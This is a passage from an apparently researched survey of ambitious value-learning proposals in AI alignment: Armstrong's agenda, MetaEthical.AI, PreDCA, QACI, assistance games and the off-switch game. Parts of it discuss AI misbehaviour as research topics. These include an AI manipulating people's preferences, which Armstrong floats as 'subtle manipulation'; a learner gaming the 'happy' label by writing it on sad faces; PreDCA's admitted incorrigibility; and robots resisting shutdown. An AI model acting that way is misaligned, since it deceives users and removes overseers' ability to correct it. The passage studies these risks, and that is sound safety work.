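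A utility function is a strange format for human preferences, which are untidy. Armstrong chose it because an agent that modifies itself is more likely to keep a utility function than a looser set of preferences, and he expected human preferences to become fixed soon anyway. One reader of the agenda was impressed but doubted this choice, because corrigibility is a property of how a machine makes decisions. Turning it into a score for states of the world takes several translations, and each one can introduce errors.

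### A worked example

The formulas in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* are more explicit than those in the agenda. The AI assigns each value v a weight w(v) between 0 and 100. It also assigns an endorsement θ(v, R) between −1 and 1, which measures how far v approves of a reward R. The AI should maximise

Θ = Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v) θ(v, R)) × R

The maximum is there to handle values such as "I'm not worried about my weight", which can cancel a wish to be slim but isn't a wish to be fat.

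Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon, wants to be slim and may want to avoid liposuction. She can have any two of these, but not all three. With invented weights of 60 for bacon, 50 for slimness and 40 for avoiding liposuction, eating bacon without the operation scores 60 and giving up bacon scores 50. Eating bacon and having the operation scores 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so the AI would favour the operation.

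Now suppose she also holds that short-term values are less important. This is a meta-preference, and we can give it a weight of 30 and an endorsement of −1 for her love of bacon. Meta-preferences can refer to one another in circles, so Armstrong put all the values in some order and let each one adjust only those that come after it:

W′(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ θ(u, v) W′(u)), summed over every value u that comes before v

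He then averaged the results over all possible orders. The meta-preference comes before bacon in half of them, which reduces bacon's weight to 30. In the other half the weight stays at 60, so the average is 45.

| When the meta-preference applies | Weight of bacon | Bacon, no operation | No bacon | Bacon and operation | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI settles the weight of bacon | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | No bacon |
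| After it settles the weight of bacon | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 | Bacon and operation |
| Average over all orders | 45 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Bacon and operation |

The agenda applies meta-preferences first, so its answer would be that she should give up bacon. The 2018 method averages over the orders, and its answer would be that she should have the operation. With the other weights unchanged, the two methods disagree whenever the meta-preference's weight is between 20 and 40.

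The weight for avoiding liposuction causes a different problem. She may never have thought about the operation, so the AI has to predict what she would think. Armstrong imagined that she would oppose it if someone described it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if they described it as a way for efficient people to optimise. His formula averages over possible futures h:

W(v) = Σ_h p(h) × [∫ γᵗ w(v, t, h) dt / ∫ γᵗ dt]

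Here p(h) is the probability of future h, w(v, t, h) is the weight she gives value v at time t in that future, and γ makes later opinions count for less. Armstrong suggested a γ of 0.999 per day, so the first 693 days count for half of the total. Suppose she would settle on a weight of 80 after hearing the first description and 0 after the second, and each is equally likely. The formula gives 40, a weight she would never hold.

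Armstrong noticed this himself and gave the example of a value that would end up at either 0 or 10. He added that if the person wanted to agree with the AI's account of her, the AI would have a reason to manipulate her into holding the average view. He limited the formula to futures in which she forms her opinions without undue influence. He said defining those futures was vital, but he had not yet done it. He later discussed the same problem of defining manipulation with Krueger.

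Armstrong's agenda relies on short questions about the present instead of averaging a person's future opinions. That leaves less room for manipulation, but both descriptions of liposuction are only a sentence long, so the one-step rule doesn't tell the AI which to use.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

A commenter on the 2018 post complained that there are a million ways to formalise human values and asked why Armstrong had chosen this one. Armstrong replied that not all his choices had deep philosophical justifications. He said he was aiming for adequacy, and that people's own meta-preferences would justify how the AI resolved their values. In the agenda, he hoped that the many remaining choices would not matter much because each would lead to a utility function that avoids disasters.

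By that standard, the two answers about bacon are equally acceptable because neither is a disaster. The standard is reasonable for choosing lunch, and perhaps for most of the choices an assistant would make. It is less reassuring for an AI that shapes the long-term future, because a small change in the relative weights of freedom and happiness could lead to very different societies. People might consider neither society a disaster and still care a great deal about which one they got.

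Armstrong also tried to take the weights from the person herself. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, a March 2019 post, the AI considers how she would trade one preference against another as each becomes more or less satisfied. For example, somebody with plenty of money and no friends would presumably give up more money for company than somebody poor and popular. This makes the weights less arbitrary in familiar conditions. But to get a full set of exchange rates, the AI has to consider situations far from her own, and Armstrong assumed that somebody would find an acceptable way to model her preferences there.

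A later post, *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, gives a more formal rule, which selects the utility function U that minimises a weighted sum of "energy" terms, each measuring how badly U fits one partial preference. A low weight means both that the person only slightly prefers one situation to another and that she doesn't much mind if the AI gets their order wrong. Armstrong thought these generally go together in people, though they need not in other agents. The rule doesn't always select a single function. If someone's only partial preferences are for A over C and for B over D, the rule doesn't determine how A compares with B. Comparing them requires either further preferences that link the two pairs or an assumption added by the designer.

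The post belongs to a series that was meant to end in a complete toy model. Armstrong said in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* that he would start with an algorithm standing in for the human and carry out every step of the agenda on it. He later marked that piece's definition of partial preferences as obsolete.

Armstrong accepted that no real AI could compute U_H exactly, since it depends on the answers to millions of questions nobody has asked. But he argued that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes. Suppose an AI considers ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can see that most people's preferences oppose total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

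One reader asked how the AI's intelligence could help if a separate algorithm produced the function for it. Armstrong answered that designers would give the AI the definition of U_H and valid ways to approximate it. His argument therefore assumes that the designers have already made the AI pursue U_H as defined. It also covers only failures people would recognise, whereas much of Dai's concern was about changes people would come to approve of.

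### Steiner's doubts about designing the parts by hand

Charlie Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for value learning, but he thought too much of it was designed by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he appealed to the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with more computing power and almost no such features then did better. Steiner suspected that value learning might go the same way. Armstrong had partly anticipated this objection. He had sketched every step instead of perfecting a few because he thought machine learning could often fill in missing details but not missing concepts.

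Steiner would reply that the concepts aren't ready either. Engineers learn how water and concrete behave before they design a dam, and he thought nobody yet understood the equivalent materials of value learning. For example, an AI trained only to predict people will tend to describe them at whatever level gives the best predictions, which may be far more detailed than the level at which people have values. Someone who wants to stay healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had recorded her wish as a set of facts about her organs would try to stop her.

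A commenter answered that generalising to new cases is a central problem in all of machine learning, and that researchers will have to solve it anyway before they can build a very capable AI. The commenter added that people learn the values of foreigners reasonably well, even though no two brains encode the world in the same way. Steiner thought this argument treated several different skills as one. A program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may become excellent at new images of those numbers, but 33 needs a sixth binary digit, and no training example used more than five. He thought moral questions about an unfamiliar future were more like converting 33. He also accepted that people who agree on all everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about trolley problems and utopias.

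The commenter suggested that the AI find every reasonable generalisation, construct cases where they conflict, and ask people about those cases. Steiner didn't trust people's answers about what an AI should do with the distant future. The commenter replied that if no human judgement is good enough, then people have no hope of building a safe AI. That seems too strong, because someone can be competent to decide how an AI should learn without being competent to answer every question it might ask. But it gives Steiner a reason to say which human judgements he would rely on.

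He was especially worried about the use of meta-preferences, since people often endorse principles about reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI applied them. In the bacon example, raising the weight of "short-term values are less important" from 30 to 60 removes her love of bacon altogether if the AI applies that meta-preference first. A person could easily agree with that statement in a questionnaire without wanting to give up every small pleasure. Armstrong's safeguards are that a weak meta-preference can't override a strong ordinary one, and that the AI keeps all her other preferences in the sum. They work only if the AI measures the weights correctly.

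Another reader questioned the step that extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. The reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and asked how standard machine learning, which Armstrong thought should be up to the task, could extend that preference. Armstrong replied that the difficulty lay in the earlier step of connecting symbols to the world, and agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do it. The reader thought an AI might first need to learn how people do philosophy. If so, the agenda depends on solving a problem close to the one Dai had raised about making AI systems good at philosophy.

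### Turchin's doubt that there is anything to find

Alexey Turchin, who also writes on AI safety, went further, arguing that "human values" are a useful way to describe people but not a real object that an AI could extract from them, and that nobody can separate them from the rest of the mind. When Armstrong asked whether the agenda had dealt with Turchin's points, Turchin said he was impressed but not convinced.

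He gave the example of choosing between tea and coffee. Before anyone asks, he may have no preference and no mental model of the choice. When asked, he might imagine, for example, a large coffee and a small tea and choose between those, but a different wording could have made him imagine something else. He thought Armstrong had moved the difficulty from values to mental models, which are just as hard to locate in the brain. Armstrong replied that the person might have tastes, a general liking for pleasure and views about how to make such choices, and that these could settle which drink he prefers. Armstrong also said that finding the models was part of the work on connecting symbols to the world.

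Turchin also pointed out that the agenda assumes one theory of the mind among many. An AI that divided the mind into libido, ego and superego might extract different values, and internal consistency would not show that either theory was right. Armstrong agreed that the outcomes could differ but asked whether either would be dramatically wrong. This repeats his appeal to adequacy, which could be tested by applying several theories to the same people and comparing the results, though Armstrong did not report doing this.

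A commenter on the 2018 post described an extreme hypothetical case in which John chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. He has no values, but neither he nor anyone else knows this. Asked whether the AI would notice, Armstrong said that it would project ordinary human traits onto John and probably classify him as something like a "crazy basic human". So the method can find values where there are none. Some of what real people do is also reflex or chance, and an AI could mistake that for preference in the same way.

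Armstrong described U_H as something people construct, so he didn't need to claim that values already exist in finished form. He considered it dangerous to assume that people could discover it, because no moral theory comes with an effective method of discovery. Turchin's argument therefore doesn't refute the agenda, but it makes the choice of construction more important, because there is no true answer to use in correcting a bad construction.

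Turchin also objected that if learning partial preferences requires detailed brain scans, an AI may need dangerously advanced technology before it knows what people want. He preferred an AI that learned social norms from existing texts and otherwise did as he asked, so that it would, for example, bring him tea without killing his cat. Armstrong thought the agenda would lead to much the same behaviour, because people like an AI to obey their orders, and it would need to be very sure of a better option before disobeying.

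People might also reject whatever function the AI produced because a machine had told them what they wanted. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing it. He also wrote that if designers were confident that the function was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people's preferences towards it. A commenter answered that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. Such manipulation also fits badly with Armstrong's efforts to keep the AI from influencing the preferences it learns.

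### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute for Aligned AI, where he worked on what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that this was the centre of the alignment problem in the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He used "model splintering" to mean that the concepts a goal is built on break down, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending those concepts to the new conditions.

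Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as when physicists kept a recognisably similar concept of energy after relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physical quantity and the feeling of being hot. The breakdown of a concept can also be trivial, as when somebody paints a car a new colour and we still call it a car.

Armstrong's formal version describes each model of the world by a set of features and the probabilities of their values. One model of a gas might use pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, while another uses moving atoms. If there is only one type of atom, the statistics of the second model can reproduce the law, and moving from the first model to the second is a pure refinement. If there are several types, the law may be slightly wrong. Armstrong admitted that this framework was so general that he could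 easily build toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails.

Armstrong's group began its experiments with pictures of faces. In the training images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". A learner can classify all of these images correctly using either the expression or the text. It may later encounter images in which the two conflict, or gain the ability to change the text. If it has learned to value the text, it could then write "happy" across sad faces and count this as a success. The group published a benchmark that tests whether an AI can detect that features which matched in training now conflict, and produce several candidate goals in response.

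This is the town with two kinds of weather in a form that a computer can work on. The training data contain only two of the four combinations of face and text, so four different rules fit them perfectly:

| Rule | Smiling face marked "sad" | Sad face marked "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the face | Happy | Sad |
| Follow the text | Sad | Happy |
| Happy only if both agree | Sad | Sad |
| Happy if either is happy | Happy | Happy |

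With three features that always vary together, there are 64 such rules, and with n features, there are 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2). An AI can't ask people about all of them, so it needs to know which ones are worth considering.

Armstrong thought his group had found a partial answer while working on an even simpler task, in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another. In training, the two digits are always the same. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images. If the AI then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the digits vary separately. If it instead sees images in which the left and right halves of a digit vary separately, it should consider the halves as features. The AI can therefore learn from unlabelled data which distinctions matter, but people still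 have to say which side of a distinction they care about.

Armstrong hoped that similar methods would help connect symbols to the world. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The theory that best fits its reward is that people want videos of happiness, and an AI that acted on this theory might fill the universe with such videos. But an AI with a good model of the world could also fairly easily consider that the videos show real people who are sometimes happy. If designers can rule out the first theory, the second may be the next most likely candidate. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. If he is right, designers could define happiness largely by pointing to examples, but he did not expect extrapolation to work well enough for vague pointing to be enough.

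Armstrong's new work changed the task more than the philosophy behind it. In 2018 he had let predicted future opinions, and even the first steps of CEV, influence the weights. In the 2019 agenda, he fixed a person's preferences at about one moment and built a utility function from them. By 2022 he was asking how an AI should keep extending people's concepts as the world changes. He told AXRP that there was no "true essence of human value" to reach, and concluded that theory alone could not show that alignment must succeed or that it must fail. He thought an AI could safely extend the partial values people have for many real and imagined situations.

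Armstrong's favourite historical example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the statement did not intend that result, but Armstrong saw a relatively straight line from one to the other. The example shows that people can extend a moral concept far beyond its first use and be glad they did. It is limited evidence that an AI could do this safely, because those who call the extension a success already hold the values it produced. Armstrong accepted that there were also failures, and said researchers needed much more experience of both.

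He listed several methods to try. An AI could rely heavily on human feedback, use an idealised form of that feedback, or take the most likely extension at each step. It could also extend a person's ordinary values first and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or extend the meta-preferences first and then fit the ordinary values to them. He said nobody knew which would work better, and he expected experiments to be more useful than theory for finding out. At the time, his group was trying to extend its work on images to reinforcement learning.

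## Other attempts since 2018 to define the values an AI should pursue

Other researchers besides Armstrong kept the ambitious goal. Turchin and Denkenberger surveyed what 22 AI safety researchers had written about human values by the beginning of 2019, and found theories that contradicted one another. Some later proposals were meant to be exact enough for a computer to follow.

Sammy Martin's essay *The Value Definition Problem* (2019) offers a way to compare these attempts. The problem is deciding what an AI should try to do to give us the best chance of a good outcome. Martin judged answers by how much easier they make alignment, how competent an AI must be to pursue them, and how good the result would be if it succeeded. Answers also range from very direct, such as writing out a utility function, to very indirect, such as CEV, which leaves the AI to work out what is good. But even with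 an indirect method, the designers have to settle some questions about values themselves. Before an AI can compute CEV, for example, somebody has to decide whose wishes count and what it means for those people to have reflected longer.

*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI?* takes nearly the opposite view. If a superintelligent AI does what its user intends, the user could tell it to "maximize ethical goodness" and get an excellent world without first working out what goodness is. The argument assumes that the user already accepts something like CEV and isn't lying about it, so the user has already made the choice Martin thought people had to make. A user who believed that goodness meant obeying his god could give the same command and get a very different world.

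### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, who came to AI safety from academic philosophy, wrote a computer program called MetaEthical.AI that defines idealised values. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Shah made similarly generous assumptions when he posed the specification problem, so Ku was trying to solve that problem much as he had stated it.

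The program takes the causal model and first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, including the person's degrees of belief and her preferences. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's outline from later that year, sets out the tests. Brain states must be translatable into states of the algorithm, so that running the brain and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the algorithms that pass, the program favours those that compress the brain's workings most, explain as much as possible, and represent the person as coherent and good at getting what she wants.

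Favouring theories on which people are good at getting what they want is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. It counts against the theory that the cake-eater prefers salad and usually chooses against her preference. The program also has evidence beyond her behaviour, because the algorithm has to match what happens inside her brain.

Next, the program idealises her values. Her decision algorithm includes higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates all the ways her life and thinking might continue and combines the values she would reach in each. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, and to those in which she revises her values in ways that satisfy her higher-order preferences and little else changes them. Ku calls any other change in values a distortion, whether it comes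 from noise, bias or mere association.

Suppose we score each of these from 0 to 1 and multiply them. With invented numbers, a person's view on how much to give to charity might develop like this:

| What happens to her | Likelihood | Meets her own standards | Free of distortion | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She drifts towards her colleagues' opinions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 39% |
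| She thinks it through with good information | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 60% |
| A cult changes her mind | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1% |

Careful thought has the most influence, even though drifting is much more likely. This is how Ku addresses the problem of mistake models, since the person's own standards determine which changes in her values are mistakes.

Finally, the program expresses everyone's idealised values as preferences about events in the world. It then combines these preferences into a single goal for the AI, using a rule called a social welfare function.

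One commenter asked how the program could recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku repeated the definition and added that we can judge a higher-order standard only by another one or by itself. This makes the definition clear, but what counts as a distortion then depends entirely on the person's standards, and doubt may be a fault by the standards of the man who wants to be certain that God exists.

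A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) raised a similar worry, suggesting that many people want to freeze their moral views because of the status games they are playing. Ku replied that conscious wishes matter little unless they agree with the standards people implicitly use when they reflect. This reply helps only if the implicit standards are better than the wishes. Ku suspected that the standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but the program does not specify what the standards are.

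The same commenter liked Christiano's indirect normativity partly because it assumes less about ethics. Ku thought that simulating a whole person was a worse starting point, because the simulation would include all of her biases, and after a long time in strange surroundings she might become a different person rather than a wiser one. Ku wanted to extrapolate only the person's reasoning about values. But Ku's program will compute the wrong goal if its theory of that reasoning is wrong, whereas Christiano's simulated people could at least discuss whether a theory was right. Ku acknowledged that the program might be brittle and hoped that a later version could revise its own theory of ethics.

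The step that combines different people's values also has problems. A reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether an AI should prefer a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to have the program rank gambles instead. Peter Eckersley objected more generally to giving an AI a single utility function, because ethicists have proved theorems that appear to show that every formal definition of what is good for a population violates some strong moral intuition. Ku's social welfare function would presumably violate one too. Armstrong would ask whether the violation was disastrous, which the theorems don't show.

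The most common doubt, raised by several readers who liked the project, was whether anyone could carry out the calculations. Ku asked them to name a function in the code that nobody knew how to compute, and said the only one was a measure of description length, which an approximation could replace. Ku said the others could be computed but would take an absurdly long time. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones. As of July 2026, Ku's list of posts contained nothing about MetaEthical.AI later than the 2021 talk, so the project seems to be dormant.

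### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) in 2022. According to *PreDCA*, an overview of the proposal, the AI should choose policies that maximise its user's utility function. It infers that function by treating the user as a program that the physical universe is running and working out what the program is trying to achieve, rather than by learning from instructions or feedback.

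The inputs are the AI's own hypotheses about the universe. Kosoy relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory meant to let an AI describe the world without putting itself at the centre, and identify the programs running in it. Under each hypothesis, the AI takes three steps.

1. It finds its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. The woman who switched it on is one, and her cat may be another, because it could have chewed through the power cable.
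2. It identifies the user among them, for example by how quickly an agent and the AI affect each other.
3. It infers the user's utility function from what she did before the AI existed, and tries to maximise it. With several users, it combines their functions.

To infer the function, the AI compares the user with random policies. A candidate function gains credit if few random policies would satisfy it as well as the user does, and loses credit if it takes a long description. Suppose Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. We'll assume, for illustration, that the basket holds 16 equally common kinds of food, half of them red. In a simplified version of the method, a candidate gains one bit of credit each time the share of random shoppers who do as well as Alice halves, and loses one bit for each bit of description.

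| What Alice might want | Length of description | Random shoppers who do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 3 bits | 1 in 16 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Anything but red things | 4 bits | All of them | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Exactly these four foods in this order | 18 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 16 − 18 = −2 |

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) disputes the view, which Kosoy attributes to Armstrong and Mindermann, that it is essentially impossible to find a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy's method distinguishes Alice's preferences from their opposites by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Reversing her preferences then explains her behaviour less well, because if she were trying to avoid red things, nobody could have done worse. Since the assumption is normative, the method doesn't refute the theorem. It also would not obviously help with the woman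 who takes cake because it is at eye level, since "take whatever is at eye level" is a short description of something she does well.

One reader worried that after observing a great many actions, the AI might conclude that a person wants to act exactly as her brain makes her act, as with the perfectly rational cake-eater. If a complete description of Alice's brain took 1,000 bits, this explanation would score worse than "red things" for the first 332 choices and better after that.

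How serious this is depends on which random policies the AI uses for comparison. If it draws simple policies more often, a policy as complicated as Alice's brain should turn up about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. An explanation that copies her brain could then get at most about 1,000 bits of credit, about as much as it would lose for the length of its description. But always picking red things is a simple policy, so that explanation would get little credit. The AI would then be best at recognising simple goals that people pursue in complicated ways.

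PreDCA is also designed to prevent the AI from influencing the values it learns. The AI learns only from people as they were before it existed, so it gains nothing by persuading or altering them later. It would therefore treat the widow's case as Armstrong's agenda does. A critic thought this might lock in the biases of present people. Kosoy did not consider lock-in a meaningful concern, because users who want humanity to keep developing will have utility functions that include that preference, but this answer doesn't cover users who don't care whether humanity develops.

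Kosoy herself listed "inherent 'incorrigibility'" among the weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its users, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility function requires. If the inference is wrong, the users may not be able to correct it, which is a large part of what the 2018 essays were meant to avoid. She hoped that better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

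Kosoy also had to address the possibility that the AI would come to believe it was in a simulation, and might then decide that whoever ran the simulation was its real user. She first proposed a classifier to recognise such hypotheses, but had no concrete plan for building one. She later thought it would be enough to discard any hypothesis with no user, or more than one, within a set causal distance of the AI. She hoped to turn this argument into a theorem.

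Kosoy thought the strongest objection to PreDCA was to its underlying theory. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, she wrote that the theory's "monotonicity principle" appears to contradict human preferences. Under this principle, an AI can't prefer that fewer computations happen, so it is hard to express most people's wish that a simulation of someone being tortured not run at all. Kosoy said that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, but she still considered PreDCA the most promising route to alignment she knew of.

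Kosoy has since revised PreDCA and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. She still calls it a candidate for a safe design in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding appeal that was online in March 2026. But her group now works mainly on more basic questions, such as how learning algorithms exploit regular structure in the world and how agents reason about their own thinking. The appeal sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none.

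### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) as an alternative to PreDCA, partly because it is hard to predict whether Kosoy's mathematics would find the part of a user's mind whose goals we would want an AI to pursue. In QACI, a person receives a question and records an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that person would have answered to a different question, rather than on anyone's inferred goals.

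The inputs are the recorded question and answer, together with the AI's hypotheses about the world. The AI finds the question as a piece of data in the world, replaces it with another, and works out what answer the changed world would contain. The new question might ask what a powerful AI should maximise, and the output is a formal goal based on her answer. Orthogonal's *The QACI alignment plan* describes QACI as one way to implement CEV or a "long reflection", in which people think for a long time before making irreversible decisions.

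QACI avoids the problem of inferring a mistake model from behaviour, because the person herself decides what she values. The AI also can't manipulate her by talking to her, since the real exchange is already over. But QACI abandons the continuing feedback that Shah thought an AI would need. Leake describes formal alignment as designing a complete goal and then building a system that wants to maximise it. *formal alignment*, a discussion of such proposals, gives their motivation as finding a goal that leads to good outcomes however capable the system pursuing it becomes, which is almost the definition of ambitious value learning.

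A major technical difficulty is finding the question and answer in a mathematical description of the universe. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines ways of cutting a piece of data out of one possible world and finding the corresponding piece in another. Most would return "garbage", but the hope is that enough would work for the right answer to stand out.

Suppose there are a million ways to locate the answer and 1,000 of them work. If the other 999,000 return random strings of 100 bits, hardly any of those strings will match each other, so the right answer will win by about 1,000 votes to one. But if 2,000 of the failures return the original answer because they never replaced the question, that wrong answer will win by two to one. The method therefore needs its errors to be scattered, which the sketch presents as a hope and does not prove.

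In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson thought they had since filled in most of the critical details. Defining the goal is only half of the plan at Orthogonal, the research organisation where they did the work. The other half is to design an AI that can pursue a formal goal.

Even if QACI's calculation were perfect, its result would depend on who answers the question. Ku's complaint about indirect normativity also applies, since the answers come from a whole person with all her biases. One defender accepted that QACI lets the user impose her values and said this was the aim. If the people answering wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, QACI would produce an AI that made diamonds. Its designers therefore still have to make the kind of choice Martin described when they decide whom to ask. It is unclear whether anyone was still developing QACI in 2026.

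### Whether there are true values to find

Yudkowsky still believed that there was a right answer for an ambitious value learner to find. In a later discussion he wrote that there is "a rescuable truth about what we want", and that CEV was his informal attempt to state it. But he thought CEV would be much harder than corrigibility to train into a dangerously intelligent system, because designers would have data only from systems weak enough to be safe. He therefore agreed with the 2018 essays about what would be easier to build first.

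A reply in the same discussion suggested that PreDCA made the problem manageable, because the universe was running people's minds before anyone switched on the AI, and such minds have approximately well-defined utility functions. Turchin had doubted that human values are well defined in this way.

Charlie Steiner also rejects it in *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), a series of essays that continues the project of value learning but denies that people have true values for an AI to discover. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. The usual explanation is that the measure differs from some true target. If human values have no true version, we need another explanation of what goes wrong when an AI optimises its model of them. Steiner compares different reasonable models of a person with one another. Armstrong thought that an AI needs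 a definition of human values to choose between such models when they conflict. Steiner treats the conflict itself as a warning. If one model of the widow scored her treatment at 0 and another scored it at 10, an AI would have a reason to be cautious, even if neither score was the true one.

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk reached a similar view by considering a thermostat. Its metal spring bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch. We can't tell whether the thermostat is trying to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter thought human desires also depend on what the brain is connected to. Ku answered that a brain can refer to outside things through its own reasoning about what causes its sensations.

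The commenter then imagined a being that could predict every particle in a person's brain. Such a being would not need to describe her as wanting anything, so Ku's claim that wants best explain a brain raises the question of who finds that explanation best. The commenter would tell the being to model people by people's own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

Ku reasonably objected to stopping there. An AI may have to rely on rough models of people, but it still needs an accurate idea of what those models are meant to approximate. Without one, it can't tell a reasonable model from an absurd one that fits the data. The commenter's instruction is a partial answer, because people would reject many of the absurd models, including the one in which the cake-eater secretly prefers salad. But people disagree about how others should interpret them, and the smoker who keeps failing to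 quit may describe himself differently from day to day.

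## The defence of preference inference in research on assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wants machines to infer people's preferences but never to treat the inference as finished. A machine that is uncertain about someone's values has a reason to ask her before it acts and to stop when she objects. If he is right, people could keep pursuing ambitious value learning and still get much of the safety that Shah and Christiano hoped narrower systems would provide. Russell and his colleagues study this idea with assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows.

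### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game, which originally had the same name as their paper. It has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
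- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which only the human observes
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less

At each step the players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. They try to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. The parameter θ could be someone's taste in coffee or a complete account of their values.

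Assistance games differ from ordinary IRL in two ways. First, the robot is rewarded when the person gets what she wants, so learning that she wants coffee doesn't make it want coffee itself. Second, she knows that the robot is learning from her, so she may act differently from how she would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

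Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two of them. A robot that starts with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes she is ignoring it, will conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate will be 0.75, so it will make 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. She accepts a slightly lower reward on her own two items to teach the robot something useful, which a mistake model that counted the staple as a slip would not capture.

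Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of its situation. Such problems are still very hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

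### Russell's case for uncertain machines

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that AI researchers have relied on a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective. He proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. He means preferences over whole futures, so an instruction is only a small piece of evidence about them. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he gave the example of a passenger who asks a self-driving car to take her to the airport and then hears that her child is in hospital. A car with a fixed objective would keep driving to the airport, while one that treated her request as part of a larger set of preferences could check whether she still wanted to go.

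Russell therefore agrees with Shah that machines need continuing information from people. But he doesn't think we would be safe if we built only tools for particular purposes, an approach close to one of Shah's alternatives. He points out that work on a system for reading cheques produced convolutional neural networks, a general technique that later transformed image recognition. This example shows that narrow research can have general results, but not that a cheque reader is dangerous, or that a narrow assistant would be dangerous while its users could still correct it.

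Rohin Shah reviewed the book in a special issue of his newsletter, and his summary includes several difficulties that Russell himself raised. People act within plans that are parts of larger plans. While Shah was writing the review, he wasn't considering whether to become a fireman, so his behaviour said little about how he would like the job. A person may also prefer one thing while experiencing an event and another when remembering it. If each person had their own assistant and Harriet was late for a meeting with Ivan, her assistant might make Ivan even later.

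Shah agreed with much of the book but thought it extremely hard to get the model linking behaviour to preferences completely right. He found it plausible that people could correct the model as mistakes appeared, because an uncertain machine would let them switch it off. He wasn't sure this would be enough.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value only the human knows. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

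Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5
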